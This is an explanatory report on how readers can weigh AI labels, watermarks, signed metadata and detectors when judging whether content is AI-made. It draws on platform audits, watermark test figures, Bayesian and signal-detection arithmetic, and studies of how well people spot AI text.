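# How people calibrate trust in AI-authored content when provenance signals are unreliable

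## What calibrated trust is and which signals it rests on

A reader's trust in AI-authored content is calibrated when their confidence in their judgments about a text, image or video matches how often those judgments are right. Calibration became a pressing problem once generative AI grew good enough that people could no longer be sure where an item came from by inspecting it closely. Companies, standards bodies and lawmakers have responded with provenance signals, which indicate how content was made. These signals include on-screen notices, hidden watermarks, signed records in the file, results from detection programs and the author's own word. Any of them can be missing or wrong, so readers need a way to decide how much weight to give each one. The methods for doing this come mostly from statistics and the psychology of lie detection.

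On the morning after a small earthquake, a reader scrolling through a feed sees a news article reporting that trains are running normally over a local bridge. The article carries no label. Directly below it is a photograph of the same bridge with part of its deck missing, and the platform has labeled the photograph "AI generated". What should the reader believe about the bridge?

That depends on three separate questions: who or what made an item (its origin), whether it shows something that happened (its authenticity), and whether the claim that comes with it is true (its accuracy). If the platform labelled the photograph correctly, the label indicates its origin. The photograph is then no longer evidence of damage, but the label does not show that the bridge is sound. The article's lack of a label establishes even less, because an AI system may have written it and got every fact right, or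 a reporter may have written it from a rumour.

After a minor earthquake in England in December 2025, someone posted an AI-generated image that appeared to show the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster badly damaged. Network Rail stopped trains until inspectors had checked the bridge, and 32 services ran late (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*).

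The answers to the three questions can combine in almost any way. An old photograph of a real flood, posted as if it were today's, has a human origin and shows a real event, but the claim attached to it is false. An AI-made illustration above a correct news report has the opposite answer to each question. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) lists the ways a political image can mislead: someone may have generated it, edited it, staged it or moved it out of context, and only some of those involve AI. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker et al., 2026), a survey of 1,354 people about AI labels, therefore paired human-made and AI-made images with both true and false claims. If an experiment used only misleading AI images, researchers could not tell whether a label made people think about the claim or merely distrust the picture.

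Origin is also a matter of degree. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) describes one writer who asks an AI system only to correct grammar, another who accepts an AI outline but writes every sentence, and a third who supplies the argument and rebuilds each paragraph of an AI draft. Which of the results are "AI-written" depends on whether the term refers to the ideas, the structure or the sentences. A draft European code of practice from March 2026 proposed separate icons for "AI generated" and "AI modified", which helps a little but, as Sekwenz points out, leaves open how much editing takes an item over the threshold.

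### Five kinds of provenance signal

The simplest signal is the author's statement about how the work was made. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn require people to disclose realistic synthetic material that could mislead viewers, for example through a switch on the upload form. A statement can include details that nobody could recover from the finished work. Schnell's essay, for example, ends by describing which AI models proposed structures, drafted passages and criticised the manuscript, and which decisions Schnell made alone. But a statement depends entirely on the author's honesty, and people who intend to deceive will not disclose their use of AI.

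A platform label is a visible notice that a site displays based on the uploader's declaration, a record that the site's own AI tool produced the item, or a hidden marker that its software found in the file. According to PPC Land's *explaining synthid*, YouTube automatically turns some hidden markers into labels that uploaders cannot change. A label is therefore no more reliable than the source it is based on, and readers cannot tell from the words "AI generated" alone which source that was.

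Watermarks, by contrast, are embedded in the content by the system that generates it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as slight biases in word choice for text and subtle patterns across the pixels for images. Policy documents sometimes also use the word for visible marks or metadata, as *AI Watermarking* (2026) documents, but here it means only the hidden kind. Detection software returns a p-value, which *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) defines as the probability of observing the content if the system that produced it had added no watermark. A very small p-value is strong evidence that a particular company's tool was used in making the item.

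A large p-value in a watermark check shows very little, because the item may come from a person, from a model that adds no watermark, or from a marked file that somebody has scrubbed. TechCabal's *What is SynthID, and how does it detect AI-generated images?* explains that OpenAI began adding Google's SynthID watermark to its images in May 2026, but the check still finds only content from tools that embed it. Even then, the watermark can be too faint to detect. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* warns of unclear results for very simple pictures and very small edits, and watermarks are typically weaker in computer code than in stories.

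Signed metadata is a record of an item's history that travels inside the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its records Content Credentials. A camera or editing program writes down where the item came from, what edits the program made and whether AI was involved. It adds a hash, a number computed from the content that changes if the content does, and signs the whole record with a private cryptographic key. Verification software then checks the signature and recomputes the hash. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), the check can find that the record is "valid" (intact, though the signer may be unknown), that it is "trusted" (the signer is also on C2PA's list) or that there are no credentials.

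This signal can help confirm genuine photographs as well as expose synthetic ones. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), lists Nikon, Leica and Canon cameras and Google's Pixel 10 phone among the devices that sign what they capture. Signing at the moment of capture also helps a photojournalist if somebody later falsely calls the picture a fake. But the signature shows only that nobody has changed the file since a given signer signed it. The scene could still be staged, the caption wrong, or the record itself inaccurate, since the owner of an ordinary PC can tamper with the program that writes it. A screenshot removes the record. For text, the standard works only in formats that can hold metadata, such as PDF and Office files, so a paragraph pasted into a post has no record.

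Automatic detectors look for traces of machine production in the words or pixels themselves, so they need no cooperation from whoever made the content. This makes them the fallback for plain text from systems that leave no mark. Their output is easy to misread because, as Schnell observes, a score of "98% AI-generated" might be a probability, a percentile, the share of sentences that look machine-made, or a similarity score written as a percentage.

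Detectors also face a limit that better engineering cannot remove. If human and AI texts are equally common, the lowest error rate any detector can reach is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of writing are. It is 0 if people and machines produce every text with the same probability and 1 if no text could come from both. Wherever the two overlap, some errors are unavoidable. Even a correct verdict supports only a limited conclusion: that a passage resembles machine output is some evidence that a machine wrote it, weaker evidence that a particular student used one, and weaker again that the student broke a rule. Young and colleagues add an uncomfortable point about good detectors. The better they perform, the more people trust them, and so the more harm their remaining mistakes do.

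### Calibration, and why blanket attitudes fail

A reader is calibrated if about 80% of the judgments they make with 80% confidence are right, and their accuracy also matches their confidence at 60% and 95%.

In a feed of 90 genuine and 10 fabricated items, a reader who trusts everything is certain about every item but wrong about 10. A reader who decides that nothing online can be trusted, and so gives every item a 50% chance of being genuine, is also miscalibrated, because 90% of the items are genuine. Both readers ignore the differences between items.

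Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, reviews lie-detection experiments in which researchers warned people that they might hear lies. The warned participants caught more lies but wrongly doubted more honest statements, and the gains and losses averaged out. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* cites large replication work on trust as a personality trait, in which more trusting people believed more of what they heard but were no better or worse at telling truth from lies. Lies are far more common in the laboratory than in daily life, so in a mostly honest environment general suspicion lowers accuracy, because there are many more true statements to doubt wrongly than lies to catch.

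Readers must also be able to tell genuine items from fabricated ones, which needs a separate measure from calibration. Someone who gives every item in the feed of 100 a 90% chance of being genuine is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which 10 are fabricated.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory supplies it by splitting performance into two numbers. Treat "AI-made" as the signal. The hit rate, H, is the share of AI-made items that a reader calls AI. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of human-made items that the reader wrongly calls AI. Then

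d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. Sensitivity, d', is the ability to tell AI-written content from human-written content, and is 0 for someone who guesses. Response bias, c, is the reader's tendency towards one answer, and is negative for "AI" and positive for "human".

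Suppose two readers each judge 100 AI texts and 100 human texts.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 90% | 50% | 70% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Reader B | 50% | 10% | 70% | 1.28 | +0.64 |

Suppose two readers, A and B, have equal ability and score the same on a test in which half the texts are AI-made, but A is quick to suspect AI and B usually assumes a human author. In a feed of 1,000 texts, 100 of them AI-made, A is right 54% of the time and wrongly accuses 450 human authors, while B is right 86% of the time and wrongly accuses 90. In a feed that was 90% AI-made, A would do better. An accuracy score from a half-and-half test is therefore a poor guide to how well a reader will do elsewhere, unless the experimenters also report the reader's bias toward one answer.

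Real biases can be far larger. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people were almost neutral, correctly recognising 85.7% of real photographs and 84.7% of AI portraits. The AI model Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96.2% of the AI portraits but accepted only 31.8% of the real photographs. Llama 4 Maverick had the opposite bias, accepting 98.5% of real photographs but catching only 9.1% of the portraits made by ChatGPT-4o.

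The split also shows whether teaching people to spot fakes improves their skill or only makes them warier. Kamali and colleagues gave 32 US government intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson on the flaws in AI images. The analysts' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%. Their sensitivity rose by 0.36, while c shifted by 0.12 towards answering "AI", a change small enough to be chance. With only 32 participants, this does not rule out some added wariness, but most of the gain looks like real skill.

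### How far a signal should move belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. Its odds form is the easiest to use:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 4 are the same as a probability of 20%. The prior odds express a reader's belief before seeing the evidence. A reader with no other information takes them from the base rate, the share of AI-made items in the pool. The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence appears in AI-made items, divided by how often it appears in human-made items.

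Schnell considers a hypothetical detector that flags 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, so its likelihood ratio is 95/5, or 19. If half of all essays are AI-made, the prior odds are 1 to 1, the posterior odds are 19 to 1, and a flag is right 95% of the time. If only 1% are AI-made, the prior odds are 1 to 99, the posterior odds are 19 to 99, and a flag from the same detector is right about 16% of the time. In a batch of 10,000 essays, that means 95 correct flags and 495 false ones.

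The base rate can matter as much as the signal. The odds that any given item is AI-made should be 16 times higher if 80% of the pool is AI-made than if 20% is. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses this figure as the ideal when measuring how strongly language models respond to a stated base rate. Few readers of a social media feed know the base rate, so even a perfect reasoner would often have to guess it.

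The same arithmetic explains why a realistic photograph is weaker evidence than it used to be. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), writing about AI-generated scientific results in *Phantom Evidence*, argue that a convincing appearance was only ever evidence because it was hard to produce without the real thing. Once fakes look convincing as often as genuine items do, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a convincing appearance is no evidence that an item is genuine. Their argument applies directly to news images.

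C2PA's own documents differ on whether to distrust a file that has no credentials. The organisation's explainer answers "Maybe" and warns against assuming anything from the absence alone, while its deployment guidance tells people to treat content with missing or invalid credentials cautiously. An invalid credential means that something has altered the file or its record, whereas a missing one is expected in any file that never passed through supporting software, and by mid-May 2026 only 54 products had passed C2PA's conformance program. As long as most genuine photographs are unsigned, a missing signature has a likelihood ratio close to 1. It would be much stronger evidence against a picture supposedly from a news agency that signs everything it publishes.

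Readers can multiply the likelihood ratios of separate signals only if the signals are independent. A reader who sees an AI label on a YouTube video and then finds a SynthID watermark in it may have only one piece of evidence, because the watermark may have triggered the label.

### When readers do not ask at all

All of this assumes that readers are already questioning what they read. Truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in a 2014 article and the book *Duped*, holds that they usually aren't. People accept messages at face value and don't consider that one might be false until something prompts them to, such as an implausible detail, an obvious motive to lie, or a warning. Levine considers this sensible, since communication could not function otherwise and most people are honest most of the time, and dropped the earlier name "truth bias" because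 "bias" sounded like a defect. The drawback is that people miss the occasional lie. Levine's favourite example is the research assistant who poses as a fellow participant in an experiment. Real participants almost never suspect, so their detection rate is near zero. When researchers ask people to sort lies from truths, accuracy is usually 54%, according to *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*.

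Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, point to a rival theory of the same credulity, in which people without good cues make an educated guess, and guess "honest" because most communication is. In Bayesian terms, they are using a prior. If this theory is right, readers who learn that fakes have become common should grow more doubtful of all content, whereas if Levine is right, the news will have little effect until something about a particular item makes them question it.

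Levine's evidence concerns people lying to people, and an AI-written article need not be a lie. Extending the evidence to machine authorship still seems reasonable for readers who assume a human author without thinking about it. Doing so also affects how to interpret experiments on AI content, because the question "Did a person or an AI write this?" can trigger suspicion just as an AI label can. Participants who have heard that question are already more suspicious than most people scrolling through a feed.

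## How often labels, watermarks and detectors fail

How much a reader should infer from an AI label depends on two rates. Coverage is the share of AI-made items that carry a label, and the false-label rate is the share of human-made items that carry one. Several groups have audited coverage for images and video since 2025, but none of them measured the false-label rate, which is harder because an auditor would need a large set of posts known to be human-made.

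Signals fail in four ways. Sometimes nobody applies one, or a platform or editing program removes it before the item reaches the reader. A signal can also wrongly mark human-made content as AI-generated, or lend credibility to something false.

### Labels that never appear

For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August 2026, using fresh accounts and 20 search words. Fifteen words concerned subjects on which deception could harm the public, such as "war", "police" and "migrants", and five concerned AI itself, such as "deepfake". The team drew a random sample of 500 posts, and at least two of three expert coders judged each one by eye. The coders counted a post as a deepfake if it realistically imitated people, places or events that exist or could exist, and if a viewer with little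 digital experience would think it was genuine.

Among the 400 sampled posts from the risky subjects, the coders found 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33%) carried a platform label. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views. Labels were much more common on posts found through the AI search words, perhaps because people who write "madewithai" under a video are also willing to tick the disclosure box.

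The 33% is a rough figure because it is based on only 43 posts, and the true rate could be between about 20% and 47%. The coders also classified posts as AI-made only if they saw clear visual signs, so they probably missed the best fakes. If most of those had no label, real coverage is lower than 33%. Five posts carried AI labels even though the coders had found no clear signs of AI in them. The study's data aren't enough to tell whether the coders missed these fakes or the labels were wrong.

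Rijsbosch and colleagues also tested the platforms directly. On 21 September 2026, they made 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded each one to every platform that accepted its format, for a total of 59 posts. A day later, 36 of the 59 (61%) had an automatic label. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. Two of the files, from the company Luma, had a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal. Excluding those files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 posts (65%), so they missed about a third of the posts that had a machine-readable signal.

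Whether a file was labelled depended heavily on the combination of tool and platform. Every platform labelled every file from Google's Gemini. X labelled files from only four of the ten companies. TikTok labelled neither of the OpenAI files, although one of them, an image, carried both signed metadata and a SynthID watermark.

Platforms label 61% of test uploads but only 33% of the deepfakes people encounter on risky subjects. The test files came straight from the generator with their signals intact, whereas real posts may have been made with tools that add no signal, passed through other apps, or had their marks deliberately removed. The 61% therefore shows roughly what the platforms' software can do in good conditions, while the 33% is closer to what readers see in a feed about a war or an election.

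Earlier audits give some idea of the direction of travel.

| Audit | What the auditors checked | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* | AI content in top search results, June 2025 | About half on TikTok, 3 of 13 posts on Instagram |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 test uploads to five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 test images and videos, five platforms | From 14% (Instagram) to 67% (LinkedIn and Pinterest) |
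| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 test uploads to four platforms | 61% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | 43 deepfakes on risky subjects | 33% |

Stanusch and colleagues, of the research group AI Forensics, searched for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland. Their TikTok figure counts creators who disclosed AI only in a hashtag, often buried in a long list of others, so it is generous. Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise a second AI Forensics audit from that summer, which examined TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI videos. Creators had labelled 30% of the posts and mentioned AI in the caption of another 12%, while TikTok itself had labelled 1%.

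Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested how well Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube label AI content. In its October 2025 test, Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos from its in-app tool. By the March 2026 test, every platform had improved except Instagram, which labelled 15 of 105 synthetic images (14%). Six months later, Instagram labelled all five files that Rijsbosch and colleagues had made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator had used tools from the same three companies. Five files are thin evidence, but Instagram appears to have fixed its labelling.

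Labelling has not improved steadily, though. According to IPTC, the standards body for the news industry, YouTube correctly labelled every OpenAI video in Indicator's March test. In September, YouTube failed to label the only OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded.

Some gaps start with the companies that generate the content. Meta sits on the steering committee of C2PA, the coalition behind signed metadata, yet Indicator found no such metadata on images from meta.ai. Other gaps come from platforms' disclosure rules. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, X does not require creators to disclose AI use, and Instagram requires it for video and audio but not for still images.

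Readers can also miss labels that are present. Instagram and YouTube put some AI labels only in the post's description, one or two taps away. In the full set of posts, 60% of Instagram's labels and 82% of YouTube's were visible straight away. People scrolling past don't see the rest, so they see labels on a smaller share of posts than the audits report.

### Signals lost on the way to the reader

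Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts, where the platform allowed it, to see which of the original signals had survived. Most had gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still detect. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. When people save a clip from one site and post it on another, the file often has no record of its origin left for the second platform to read, even if that platform's software works perfectly.

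OpenAI has tried to get round this by pairing signed metadata with the SynthID watermark. The watermark holds less information, but OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that it survives more handling. Anyone can check a file for both signals on a public web page called Verify, which now accepts images, audio and PDFs.

Watermark detection worked on a picture that Donald Trump's Truth Social account posted on 6 September 2026. It showed the actor Robert De Niro in a "Trump Is My President" T-shirt, with a caption suggesting that he was coming round to Trump. The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) ran the picture through Verify, which detected a SynthID watermark from OpenAI's tools. A separate detector, Hive, rated the picture 99.5% likely to be AI-generated. The watermark had survived whatever happened to the picture between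 generation and posting, but it did nothing for readers who didn't think to download the picture and check it.

A clean result from Verify, as from any watermark check, is much weaker evidence than a positive one. OpenAI says its own images may predate the signals or come from a product that doesn't add them, so Verify gives no verdict when it finds nothing. It also looks only for OpenAI's signals. In August 2026 Indicator looked for equivalent tools at thirteen AI companies, found detectors for six, and fooled all but one of them. A reader who got clean results from all six for an unlabelled picture would still not know whether it came from one of the other seven companies.

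### Signals on human-made content

Readers can also mistake real photographs for AI-generated ones, often because of accurate metadata. Modern phones merge several exposures, remove noise, sharpen edges and sometimes reconstruct detail, and some of this processing uses AI models. In *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI*, a Czech article on photography, Vít explains that Google's Pixel phones record this processing in the file's signed metadata. When the owner uploads an ordinary photograph to X, a notice can appear under it saying that AI helped to make it. The metadata is correct, but a reader who sees the notice will probably conclude that the scene is made up.

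Meta's label is similarly broad. Stanusch and colleagues quote the company as saying that its systems look for a signal showing that someone edited an image using AI. The same "AI info" label can therefore appear on a fully generated scene and on a retouched holiday photo.

A text watermark is carried by the words an AI system chooses, and when a system translates, it chooses all of them. A researcher who drafts a paper in Portuguese and asks Anthropic's Claude for an English version will get back a text with Claude's watermark throughout, although every idea and argument came from a person. Proofreading is less clear. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists it among the uses that can leave a mark on human writing, while Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a few corrected commas usually give the watermark too little to attach to. Both documents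 claim only that the mark means Claude was probably involved, so an editor or teacher who treats it as proof that a machine wrote the text is claiming more than Anthropic does.

No audit gives an error rate for AI labels. The closest evidence is a study, cited by Sekwenz, of TikTok's COVID-19 warning labels. Researchers checked videos by hand and found that 37.3% contained benign information but carried a warning, while 7.7% were harmful or misleading and carried none. Those labels belonged to a different system with a different trigger, so the figures are not an estimate for AI labels, but they show that a large platform can run a labelling scheme for a long time with a high rate of false alarms.

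Creators whose real work is wrongly classed as synthetic risk losing their audience as well as being labelled. Platforms report their moderation decisions to a public EU database. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 99.97% of the "synthetic media" decisions Instagram filed there between January 2025 and September 2026 removed or demoted the post. Sekwenz warns that these posts may not all have been restricted for being synthetic, and many surely broke other rules.

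YouTube partly addresses this by letting creators remove labels applied by its internal detection system, but not labels based on more reliable signals. This seems sensible, but it would not help the owner of the Pixel phone, whose problem is how the platform interprets genuine metadata.

### Signals that vouch for something false

A missing label leaves readers roughly where they started, but a valid signature on a fabricated picture pushes them towards the wrong answer.

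On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw that let the camera sign a picture taken on another, uncertified camera. A few weeks later, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he got it to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. Nikon suspended the service, told customers that the credentials on their existing pictures no longer proved anything, and revoked every certificate it had issued.

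The tools available at the time still accepted the pug image after the certificate was revoked, because they did not check for revocation unless the user changed the default setting. When Horshack forced the check, the image failed, as it should have. The suspension also did not stop a camera that already held a certificate from signing new pictures, as long as its owner kept it away from Nikon's cloud service. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the revocation check automatic.

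Horshack's signed image of a pug as an airline pilot was a demonstration, and it was obviously fake. The same signature on a believable picture of a bombed street could have misled people. One working flaw can make signatures from a particular camera and period worthless as evidence. It makes sense to stop relying on Z6 III signatures from those weeks, but signatures from other cameras keep their value unless someone finds a similar flaw in them.

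### How accurate text watermarks and detectors are

The audits above all concern images and video. For writing, most of the evidence comes from the companies that make the watermarks. It covers how well the watermarks work in tests, with very little on how often readers encounter them.

Where several words would do equally well, a text watermark uses a secret key to choose among them, and software with the key can later check whether the choices match it. Each choice adds evidence, so detection works better on long passages than on short ones. Anthropic points out that after "2 + 2 =" there is no choice for the watermark to influence.

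In October 2026, OpenAI began putting a watermark called textGrain into text to comply with EU law. ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex will add it by default in the EU, and business customers who use OpenAI's programming interface can choose whether to add it. In its tests, OpenAI set the detector so that it should wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked texts. According to a Chinese news report, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), the detector caught about 95% of psychology passages of 400 tokens (about 300 English words) and about 80% of those of 200 tokens (about 150 words). It did worse on mathematics, where there is less freedom in the wording.

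Editing reduces watermark detection much more than short length does. When the testers replaced a tenth of the words in a 400-token passage with synonyms, detection fell from 92% to 66%. With a quarter of the words changed, it fell to 17% (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). People often revise AI drafts that heavily without trying to hide anything. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, and these results support that description.

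In December 2026 Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reported detection rates of 91–95% with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of OpenAI's target. Each company tested its own system using its own methods, so the comparison does not show which watermark is better. The Next Web (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had published no false-positive or false-negative rates, and argued that these are the figures a teacher or an editor most needs.

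For an unedited 200-token passage, the likelihood ratio described in the previous section is 80 for a hit on OpenAI's watermark, because a hit has a probability of 80% if the text is marked and 1% if it isn't. Even after a quarter of the words have changed, a hit multiplies the odds by 17. A miss in that edited passage has a probability of 83% if the text came from OpenAI's model and 99% if it did not. That ratio of 0.84 should barely change a reader's estimate, and it covers only OpenAI's model, not AI-written text in general.

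Ordinary readers cannot use OpenAI's or Anthropic's text detectors. OpenAI limits access to approved researchers and professional organisations, and Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational organisations. The Next Web says the watermark catches honest users and misses those who set out to avoid it. Most people with watermarked text in their documents will therefore probably be those who saw no reason to hide it.

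Automatic detectors, which need no watermark key, have an uneven record. In 2023 OpenAI released a detector that caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, then withdrew it within six months. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers*, published the same year, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from an English-language proficiency test. On average the detectors labeled 61% of these essays AI-generated, though they rarely flagged essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors counted predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their wording more predictable.

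Newer detectors are much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared four detectors on passages of many kinds and lengths. Only Pangram could keep false positives at or below 0.5% without missing a large share of the AI texts. Its accuracy still depends on the kind of writing, and in June 2026 Indicator reported that it often misclassified AI-written verse. As the 2023 essays showed, a low average false-positive rate also doesn't guarantee a low rate for every group of writers, so a school with many second-language students would want the rate for that group before acting on a flag.

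These errors therefore affect fairly predictable groups, including people who write in a second language, people who use AI to translate or polish their own work, and photographers whose phones process pictures with AI. Sekwenz adds that classification errors may affect some languages and cultures more than others. People who use AI to deceive and take some care over it are the least likely to be caught by any of these signals.

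### What a label is worth in a feed of 1,000 posts

Suppose a feed contains 1,000 posts, of which 200 are AI-made. Coverage is 33%, the rate Rijsbosch and colleagues found for deepfakes on risky subjects. The false-label rate is assumed to be 1% because nobody has measured it.

If 200 of 1,000 posts are AI-made, and labels appear on 66 of those and on 8 of the 800 human-made posts, then a labelled post has an 89% chance (66 out of 74) of being AI-made. Of the 926 unlabelled posts, 134 are AI-made, or 14.5%. Before looking for a label, a reader should put the chance at 20%, so seeing a label raises the estimate by 69 percentage points, and seeing none lowers it by less than six.

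The table repeats the calculation for 61% coverage, the figure from the upload test, and for 90%, which is well above what any audit has found across a range of platforms. It also gives results for a 5% false-label rate.

| Coverage | Labelled post is AI-made (1% false labels) | Labelled post is AI-made (5% false labels) | Unlabelled post is AI-made (1% false labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 89% | 62% | 14.5% |
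| 61% | 94% | 75% | 9% |
| 90% | 96% | 82% | 2.5% |

The false-label rate strongly affects how far to trust a label, but it barely changes what a missing label means, which depends mainly on coverage. At 33% coverage, raising the false-label rate from 1% to 5% sharply reduces the value of a label, but the chance that an unlabelled post is AI-generated only rises from 14.5% to 15%. The audits measured coverage but not the false-label rate, so any estimate of how far to trust a label rests on a guess.

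The share of posts that are AI-made also matters. Deepfakes made up about 11% of the sampled posts on risky subjects. If 110 of the 1,000 posts are AI-made, and coverage and the false-label rate stay at 33% and 1%, a labelled post has an 80% chance of being AI-made and an unlabelled one has about an 8% chance. Coverage is probably far lower for plain text than for images, since text gives platforms so few provenance signals to read. If no texts are labelled, the absence of a label doesn't change the probability that a text is AI-made.

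The calculation also assumes that every AI-made post is equally likely to be labelled. In practice, the chance is highest for posts by people who disclose willingly and lowest for posts by people who remove the marks. At 90% coverage, 20 of the 812 unlabelled posts would still be AI-made, and posts made to deceive would probably be over-represented among those 20.

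## Telling AI text from human text by reading it

Labels and watermarks rarely reach readers of plain text, so most people who wonder whether a machine wrote something can judge only by the words. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people read self-descriptions of the kind found on job, dating and home-rental sites, some written by people and some by language models of the GPT-3 era. In the three main experiments, readers identified the author correctly 50 to 52% of the time, which is about chance. Paying readers for accuracy made no real difference (51.6%), and neither did telling them after each answer whether they were right (51.2%).

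The readers agreed with one another slightly more often than chance because they shared rules of thumb, most of which were wrong. They suspected AI when a profile had grammatical mistakes, long words or unusual phrases, although all three were more common in the human profiles. They took the word "I" and mentions of family as signs of a human author, but neither reliably indicated who had written the profile.

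The profiles contained some usable evidence of authorship. Jakesch and colleagues asked a separate group of 1,300 people whether profiles were nonsensical or repetitive, without asking who wrote them. Those answers alone were enough to classify 58.8% of the profiles correctly as human-written or AI-written. Readers who had to judge authorship noticed the same flaws but gave as much weight to misleading signs.

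Anyone who knows which mistakes readers share can exploit them. The researchers trained software to predict which profiles readers would take for human, and used it to select AI-written profiles. Readers judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles written by people.

### Later results run from chance to nearly perfect

Experiments with newer models have reached very different answers. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) showed 1,054 people news fragments and had them mark on a slider how sure they were that a human or a machine had written each one. The 2,318 ratings did not differ reliably between human and machine fragments, and readers did no better with the weakest of the six models than with the strongest. This evidence is weaker than it looks because about 98% of the fragments came from machines, so the comparison includes very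 few human texts. The published counts also conflict, since 2,318 ratings from 1,054 people is about two each, but the paper reports a minimum of five.

Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, tested people on 500 texts in ten genres, half written by humans and half by AI. After the researchers discarded low-quality responses, 7,943 judgments from 214 people remained. About 59% were right, with a slight lean towards answering "human". For a reader with no lean, 59% corresponds to a d' of about 0.46, so the skill is real but small. Two automatic detectors reached 88% on the same texts.

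*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 covering text, images and voices. Researchers reported no confidence that people could beat chance in 17 of the studies, and reported confidence that they could in six. Only two of the 24 accuracy estimates for text were significantly above 50%. That count may understate readers' ability, because Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of readers and ignored how many texts each one judged. In one study, two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy course spotted AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but with only two readers the result could not count as significantly above 50%.

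The most striking success comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), in which nine paid freelancers read newspaper and magazine articles of under 1,000 words. For each human article, an AI model wrote another with the same title and subtitle. Every reader judged a batch of 60 articles, half human and half AI-written, and explained each verdict.

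Four of the nine never used AI, or used it only for tasks other than writing. They caught 56.7% of the AI articles but wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, barely better than guessing. The other five used AI heavily for writing work such as editing and copywriting. They caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones, with no training or feedback from the researchers. These five then judged another 240 articles, and their majority vote was wrong on one of all 300.

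In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) looked for the upper limit of people's ability to tell AI text from human text. They tested 19 people who research or build language technology, each reading in their native language, on nearly 9,000 examples from 16 datasets in nine languages. Average accuracy was 87.6%.

### Why the results differ

Practice is the most likely reason for the largest gaps between readers. Russell and colleagues started with five readers, one of whom edited AI text every day and scored almost perfectly. They then recruited four more people with similar working habits, and all four did about as well. However, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, asked 254 Czech speakers how often they used language models and found that frequent users were no better at detecting AI text. Their question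 covered any kind of use, and people who edit AI drafts for a living may learn the common faults of AI text in a way that people who ask a chatbot for recipes don't. That would reconcile the two findings, but it remains a guess because the American study had only nine readers.

The form of the task also matters. Most of the specialists in the study by Wang and colleagues saw two texts side by side and knew that exactly one came from a machine. Someone reading an unlabelled article has nothing to compare it with. Signal detection theory gives a rough conversion for a reader with no lean towards either answer:

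accuracy on a single text = Φ(d' / 2)

accuracy in choosing between two texts = Φ(d' / √2)

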